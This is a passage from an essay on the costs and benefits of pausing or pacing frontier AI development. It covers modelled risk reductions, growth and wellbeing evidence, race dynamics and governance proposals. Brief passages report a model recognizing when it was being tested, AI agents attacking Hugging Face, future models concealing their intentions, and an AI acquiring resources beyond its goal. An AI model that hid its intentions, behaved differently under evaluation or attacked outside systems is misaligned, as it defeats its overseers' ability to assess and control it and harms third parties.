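| Pause, with freed computing power for safety | −54.8 points | −4.9 points |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | −12.3 points | −3.6 points |
| Only older models may help with AI research | −6.8 points | +16.8 points |
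| More for safety at customers' expense, without slowing development | −29.1 points | none |

Minimum shares leave less computing power for capability research, so the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra time raises the risk by 5.4 points, to about 80 percent. But the rule lowers the risk by almost 59 points if safety research works as well as Gan's fitted figure suggests. Given only these two possibilities, the rule lowers the expected risk if the research has more than about an 8 percent chance of being that productive. The 5.4-point increase depends on keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If Gan instead keeps the dangers of the models fixed, the full-speed risk without any safety knowledge is 99.6 percent, and the rule adds only 0.24 points.

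A strict monthly limit on risk could raise total risk if safety research is unproductive. In Gan's simulation, when safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the laboratory falls 25 months behind schedule and total risk rises by 6.6 points. When it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months and total risk rises by 20 points, because people are exposed for years to risk just below the monthly limit.

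An early pause lowers the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything during it. The laboratory waits while its models are still fairly safe, then uses its extra computing power to pass more quickly through the dangerous levels. This benefit could disappear if rushing makes each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about computing power left unused under an international agreement.

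Companies can use spare chips during a pause to make existing models cheaper, but not if the same chips go to safety research. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause reduces the risk by only 12 points if customers get all the spare chips, compared with 55 if safety research gets them. People who argue that a pause would be cheap and greatly improve safety may be counting the same chips twice. In his companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety. If capability research does, customers keep their share and researchers have more time to learn, but people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

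Gan also finds that an early pause usually works better than a late one, whereas Bostrom prefers to wait until AGI exists. A one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier findings lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, it is best to start after about nine months, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Starting a pause after about 16 or 17 of the 18 months increases the risk, because the existing model is already so dangerous.

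### How well anyone can measure safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Amodei considers today's models well worth studying but does not estimate how much this would reduce the risk. Gan estimates the effect of a year's pause, but he derives his figure from a single judgment about how much limits on risk would help.

Small changes to that judgment have large effects. If a year's pause lowered the risk from 75 percent to 50 instead of 40, the productivity of safety research would be about 70 percent of Gan's fitted figure. With his other assumptions unchanged, guaranteeing both limits would then cost close to 13 percent of five-year service value instead of 4.1. If the pause lowered the risk only to 60 percent, productivity would be about 42 percent of the fitted figure, and no policy could guarantee both limits. Present evidence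 seems too weak to tell these cases apart.

Researchers could measure parts of the answer by hiding flaws in models and counting how many a new testing method finds, or by checking whether a method developed on one model still works on the next. The second test would help show how long safety knowledge stays useful, which matters a great deal for the timing of a pause. But finding twice as many hidden flaws does not necessarily halve the chance of catastrophe, and a future model might conceal its intentions in ways no present model can. Some research improves both safety and capability, so regulators could struggle to tell how much safety research a company does.

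Deciding whether a one-year pause is worthwhile takes much less precision than guaranteeing a monthly limit. If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted figure, the pause removes about 63 percent of the risk. In the earlier worked example with 10 percent growth, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent needs the pause to remove about 15 percent of it with logarithmic utility, or 3 percent with a curvature of 2. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan's figure, the pause would still remove about 8 percent of the risk, enough to justify it at the higher curvature but not with logarithmic utility. The safe year that a pause provides is worth less when the risk is small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent, as the accurate forecasters did, would therefore need the pause to remove about 0.27 percentage points with a curvature of 2, which is about 70 percent of the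 risk, and more than all of it with logarithmic utility. A 63 percent reduction would not be enough in either case.

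## The case against acceleration as the default

Estimates of what a pause would cost usually compare it with a world in which companies develop AI as fast as they can. If people would have $100 without a pause and $80 with one, the difference is $20 whether we call it a cost of pausing or a benefit of speed. But many people also treat fast development as the default policy, to be continued unless someone proves that slowing down is better. When the evidence is poor, the choice of default can determine which policy is chosen.

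In the earlier worked example with 10 percent growth and logarithmic utility, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.84 percentage points. Nobody can currently show whether it would, so the policy depends on who has the burden of proof. Companies carry on if supporters of a pause have to prove that it would, and stop if they themselves have to prove that it wouldn't.

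### The case for speed

Two centuries of progress are the best argument for making speed the default. Around 1800, about four in ten children died before age five, and fewer than one in 25 do now. Global life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to about 73. Most people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with roughly a tenth today.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won the Nobel prize in 2025, argues that these gains could not have continued without new technology. Countries can also grow by accumulating capital, trading more or improving their institutions, but the returns from each eventually diminish. Technology may escape that limit because science keeps making new inventions possible. If he is right, a society that gave up on new technology would eventually stop growing.

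Growth also makes redistribution easier. Suppose the poorest fifth of households receive 5 percent of a country's income. If the economy grows 2 percent in a year, the government can give them half of the added income, which raises their incomes by 20 percent, and everyone else still gets about 1 percent more. Without growth, the same transfer would take about 1 percent from everyone else, who would probably resist it.

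Regulators tend to err towards delay. An official who approves a harmful drug may lose their job, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know whom to blame. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The agency was reacting to an earlier trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. The ban kept researchers from finding out whether a vaccine would have worked, so we can't blame it for all the deaths.

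The historical record justifies a presumption in favor of new technology, but it includes only technologies whose accidents left most people alive to learn from them, because no one would have survived to record an invention that killed everyone. The record is therefore good evidence about AI as an ordinary technology but poor evidence about whether AI could kill everyone, which is the danger that worries people who want a pause.

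### Two movements for progress

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, including Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Its supporters want AI to develop without restrictions and expect competition in free markets to handle any dangers better than governments would. Most consider the existential risk negligible. The founders also argue from physics that the universe tends towards greater entropy (roughly, disorder), that life speeds this up by using energy, and that civilization should therefore use as much energy as it can. This argument is weak because the fact that something tends to happen doesn't make it good or give us a duty to help it along.

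In *Tech Strikes Back*, Asparouhova (2024) calls accelerationism an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. A reader can agree that the gloom needed correcting and still reject the movement's arguments from physics.

Progress studies is more academic than e/acc. The economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison proposed it in 2019 as a field that would study why some places and periods advance faster than others, and how to repeat their success. Its researchers mostly value progress for its benefits to people, such as longer lives and less poverty, so they can accept that a particular technology might do more harm than good. E/acc supporters, by contrast, come close to treating acceleration as the goal itself.

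The two movements also react differently to proposals for pacing AI. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by writers from the Institute for Progress, which favors faster progress, breaks the July statement by AI company employees into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. It warns against taking a slowdown lightly but supports inexpensive preparations for one. It treats speed as a default that evidence could overturn, whereas it is hard to imagine what evidence would persuade a committed supporter of e/acc.

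### Which speed is the default?

People who want AI development to continue as before also have to specify which period's pace they mean. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a METR study at Anthropic, which found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which is skeptical of the whole debate about pacing, reports METR's guess that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

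The finding is open to doubt because Anthropic removed a lot of the data from the public version, and critics think the company's fast-growing spending on computing power could explain much of the improvement. But if METR is right, Anthropic could halve its rate of progress and still be moving as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, when hardly anyone thought AI was slow, so returning to that pace would require a slowdown.

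### Extra income for people who are already rich

O'Neill and colleagues report that post-growth scholars criticize the pursuit of GDP partly because they think more income doesn't significantly improve people's wellbeing once their needs are met. If that were true, rich countries would lose little of value when a pause delayed their growth. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim.

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed about 450,000 responses to a survey of Americans. They found that people's daily mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000 a year, although their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth published a study that used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. In his data, mood kept improving well above $75,000.

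Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. They found that happiness leveled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, starting at an income of about $100,000. Money probably can't do much about some causes of misery, such as bereavement or depression. For most people happiness kept rising with income, and for the happiest it rose faster at high incomes.

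In these studies, happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, as in the logarithmic utility function used earlier. An extra $10,000 raises happiness about eight times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $200,000, so the critics are right that growth in rich countries adds less happiness per dollar. But AI might multiply incomes rather than add a few thousand dollars to them, and if this pattern held, a tenfold rise would still bring a large gain in happiness.

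The critics have a better argument, which the economist Richard Easterlin made in 1974. Surveys that find richer people are happier compare people at one time, and the richer ones also have higher status. If everyone's income doubles, nobody's status rises. American income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but Americans don't report being happier on average.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reply that much of that growth went to the richest households, and that in most other countries with good data, people have become more satisfied as incomes rose. Swedish lottery winners also remain more satisfied with their lives for over a decade after a large prize. This is good evidence that money itself helps, because winners are chosen at random. But a lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbors, so the study can't show what happens when everyone gets richer together,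 which is the question that matters for economic growth and is still open.

GDP can also understate what rich people gain. *AI anxiety*, a pro-growth piece, points out that people in richer societies have historically chosen shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. If AI lets them do so again, they could be much better off while GDP grows modestly. A retired couple with no use for a second car may still badly want a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The evidence on income has little bearing on health, which the earlier estimates suggest is the larger loss from delay for people who are already comfortable.

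### Growth that costs more than it yields

In *The Costs of Economic Growth* (1967), the economist Ezra Mishan argued that congestion, noise and spoiled countryside were undoing much of what people gained from higher incomes, and that growth could continue only if people stayed discontented with what they had. Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, later called growth uneconomic when the resources and wellbeing lost to extra production are worth more than the extra goods.

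Suppose a new data center provides $100 million worth of services a year but does $120 million of damage to its neighbors through noise, air pollution and water shortages. GDP rises by up to $100 million, while people are $20 million worse off overall. If the neighbors buy air filters, GDP may rise further.

Most economists would agree with Daly about this data center. They would usually tax the company by the amount of the damage, so that it would build only where the benefits exceed the harm. O'Neill and colleagues recommend such taxes too. The dispute is over whether taxes and better technology can keep the damage within limits while total output keeps growing.

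That depends on decoupling, meaning growth in output without matching growth in resource use or pollution. Britain's economy has grown by around 80 percent since 1990, while its domestic greenhouse gas emissions have fallen by about half. Counting the emissions from making its imports reduces the fall but doesn't reverse it. Emissions can therefore decline in a growing economy, but they may not decline fast enough. In 2023, Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel identified 11 rich countries that had cut their carbon emissions, including those from imports, while their economies grew. At the pace they had achieved, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

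Very fast growth would make the problem much harder. The table shows how quickly resource use or pollution per dollar of output would have to fall each year to offset growth.

| Yearly growth | Yearly fall needed to keep the total constant | Yearly fall needed to cut the total by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7% |
| 4.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 23% | 27% |

Worldwide, carbon emissions per dollar of output have fallen by at most about 2 percent a year in recent decades. O'Neill and colleagues think the scale of an AI boom would probably overwhelm any improvement in efficiency. They point to the rebound effect, where the owners of a factory that becomes more efficient tend to produce more instead of keeping the savings.

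Optimists answer that a boom on that scale would also bring better technology, since the same AI that raises output could design cheaper batteries or cleaner cement. Mokyr goes further, saying humanity needs growth to cope with climate change and ageing populations. O'Neill and colleagues reply that countries already have the technology to deal with climate change and lack only the political will. Their claim is largely right for electricity, because solar and wind power are now cheap, but less convincing for steel, cement and long-haul flights, which still have no cheap, clean substitute.

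It is hard to justify a pause in frontier development on the grounds of environmental harm from data centers. A cap on pollution would address pollution directly, while a pause would let existing data centers go on using electricity and water. *Iron Makes Iron* warns of repeating what it describes as the climate movement's drift from concern about carbon emissions to hostility to energy use in general. It notes that energy use per person is closely linked to wealth and health.

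Growth through AI could also have costs that a pollution tax would miss. O'Neill and colleagues examined 417 occupations and found that people in the jobs rated easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfied with their work. With 2023 ratings, which take account of language models, that link weakens or even reverses, because AI can now do some of what teachers, therapists and senior executives do. Both sets of ratings measure the potential for automation rather than actual job losses. If people lost work they loved, higher incomes would not fully make up for it.

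### AI in an economy built for growth

O'Neill and colleagues also argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy whose goal is growth, partly because competition for profit leaves companies little time for safety. To reduce the danger, they want to replace maximization with sufficiency, guided by the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health and education, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take. An AI system designed this way would try to keep everything between the two rings without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They contrast this with Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible.

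A limited goal is probably safer than an unlimited one, but it doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make only a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. An AI told to make sure everyone has enough to eat could have the same trouble. Developers would still need a way to make the system stop when people want it to, which is the original alignment problem.

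The ownership proposals address competition more directly. O'Neill and colleagues want governments to treat AI as a global commons, a shared resource managed by many overlapping bodies. Leading laboratories would become collectively owned nonprofits, or countries would build advanced AI together at an institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. O'Neill's group also favors a non-agentic "scientist AI", proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world to researchers without acting in it.

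OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, created a commercial arm because it needed far more money than donors would give, and eventually became one of the fiercest competitors in the industry. This history supports the claim that competition pulls laboratories away from their original purpose. It also suggests that changing one company's legal form achieves little if its rivals can still raise billions from investors.

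A dangerous race does not require a profit motive. American scientists built the first nuclear weapons for their government, which feared that Germany would build them first. Two post-growth countries that distrusted each other might race to build superintelligence for the same reason.

O'Neill and colleagues argue for their central claim but do not model or test it, so they can't say how much safer a post-growth economy would be. They suggest using existing ecological models of the economy to examine AI scenarios, which would at least give estimates of resource use and inequality. But these models would reveal little about whether an AI obeys its developers. And if advanced AI is only a few years away, changing the goal of the economy would take too long. The parts of their program that could be adopted in time, such as limits on computing power, don't require giving up on growth.

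### Slowing one technology and keeping the rest

Grace thinks people too readily assume that technology advances along a fixed path, when the world barely pursues most of the technologies it could. Some of these are useless, but she also lists valuable ones that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Her list also includes the strep A vaccine, which is the best example of excessive caution but also evidence that societies can hold back a useful technology when they want to.

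Neglect alone can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The history of penicillin supports Grace's conclusion that economic pressure is weaker than people think, but it is also an example of how harmful delay can be.

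Her list shows that selective slowing is possible, but it doesn't show that slowing is wise, and some of these decisions now look like mistakes. AI also differs from most technologies on the list because companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and hope to use it in almost every other field. That makes slowing AI harder and more expensive, for the reasons Barnett gave when he compared a pause with halting electricity.

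The usual objection is that a rival would go ahead anyway. Grace replies with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. But if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. The table gives a player's average gain or loss.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
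|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

When the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so both hold back if they expect restraint and both build if they expect a race. Below 45 percent, each would build regardless of what the other did, and above 90 percent neither would build. Grace made up these payoffs and notes that extinction is much worse than they imply. If catastrophe counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, players who trusted each other to hold back would do so once its chance passed about 8 percent. Players who expected the other to build would still build until the chance reached 90 percent.

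Trust therefore matters as much as the size of the danger. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a similar model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, not when chips run short. The columnist complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs of his essay on chips and only one sentence on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

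As the leader, the United States may also have room for some restraint. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that pacing might slow the country little or not at all overall. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

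Governments could also be selective within AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would get nearly three times as much computing power, while the most advanced models would improve more slowly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping such research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI very rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough and want governments to use it to prepare stricter rules.

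*Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but warns that restrictions could spread. A rule against runaway self-improvement could become a rule against any use of AI to improve AI, which researchers have done for years, or a ban on progress in fields such as biomedicine. Lawmakers can lower this risk by defining narrowly what they restrict. Caps on computing power are clear but blunt, because the same research might improve both a model's knowledge of cancer and its ability to write its own successor.

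### Going slower to get there sooner

Some people support pacing because they want AI to advance quickly. Rao (2026) sums up this position in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast ...". The line adapts a military saying about doing things carefully to avoid having to redo them. Rao first published the essay in his newsletter on 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeared.

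Whether slowing AI development would lead to faster progress in the long run depends on how likely accidents are and how governments would respond to them. Suppose companies working at full speed have a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that leads governments to ban frontier development for ten years. On average they work for ten years and then stop for ten, so their long-run speed is half of full speed. If they worked at 80 percent of full speed and this cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, their long-run speed would be about 73 percent of full speed, so slowing down would get them further. But if the chance at full speed were only 2 percent a year, their long-run speed without slowing down would be about 83 percent, which is more than they could reach by working at 80 percent of full speed.

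Nuclear power fits the first case fairly well, since several countries stopped building reactors, or closed them, after accidents elsewhere. So far AI looks more like the second. OpenAI paused training for weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but no government imposed a ban, though a worse accident could change that quickly.

This argument should appeal to people in progress studies, because they only have to accept that accidents can slow progress. It justifies caution only to the extent that faster progress later makes up for the delay. Someone who fears extinction would want more caution, since no one would be left to resume the work.

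### Who should set the pace

People who agree on a slowdown may still disagree about who should control it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because its managers could speed up AI development when society is ready and slow it down when it isn't. But he says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

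AI companies know the most about their models, which makes them the obvious candidates to set the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can worsen the harms from AI, and concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite these worries. Amodei compares outside evaluators with bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them.

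OpenAI's conduct supports Karpf. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company's safety framework has allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The podcast also says that outside testers could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, partly because the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released the model anyway, though the company had earlier paused its largest training run to improve security.

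Governments can impose penalties, but a column in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually end up controlling the regulations meant for them. The column also expresses doubt that anyone could enforce a speed limit on self-improvement. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, however, a data center where an AI model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would help if auditors could get inside.

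In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz accepts that a deliberate path requires some group with the power to choose it. He shares the worry about giving anyone that power but thinks the answer is to design the arrangement well. O'Neill and colleagues would involve ordinary citizens directly through citizens' assemblies and public deliberation. That would suit the problem better than leaving the decision to experts, because knowing a lot about AI gives them no special authority on how much risk other people should accept in return for faster growth.

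Americans seem to favor slower AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of them, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. But a person can believe this and still oppose a pause.

Survey questions are more informative when they mention a tradeoff. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80 percent chose the rules and about 9 percent chose speed. Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be, and few people would oppose something described as "rules for safety."

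The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter, asked a stronger question that autumn and got a similar answer. Nearly two-thirds of the Americans it surveyed said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. The word "superhuman" probably made respondents think of the danger, and they did not have to weigh that danger against any benefits they might lose.

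A survey would better reflect the actual choice if it asked whether people would accept a year's delay in new medicines to cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4 percent. Many respondents would find those numbers hard to judge, as experts do. The survey would also need to include people outside the United States, who make up about 96 percent of those at risk and have the least say in how fast AI is developed.
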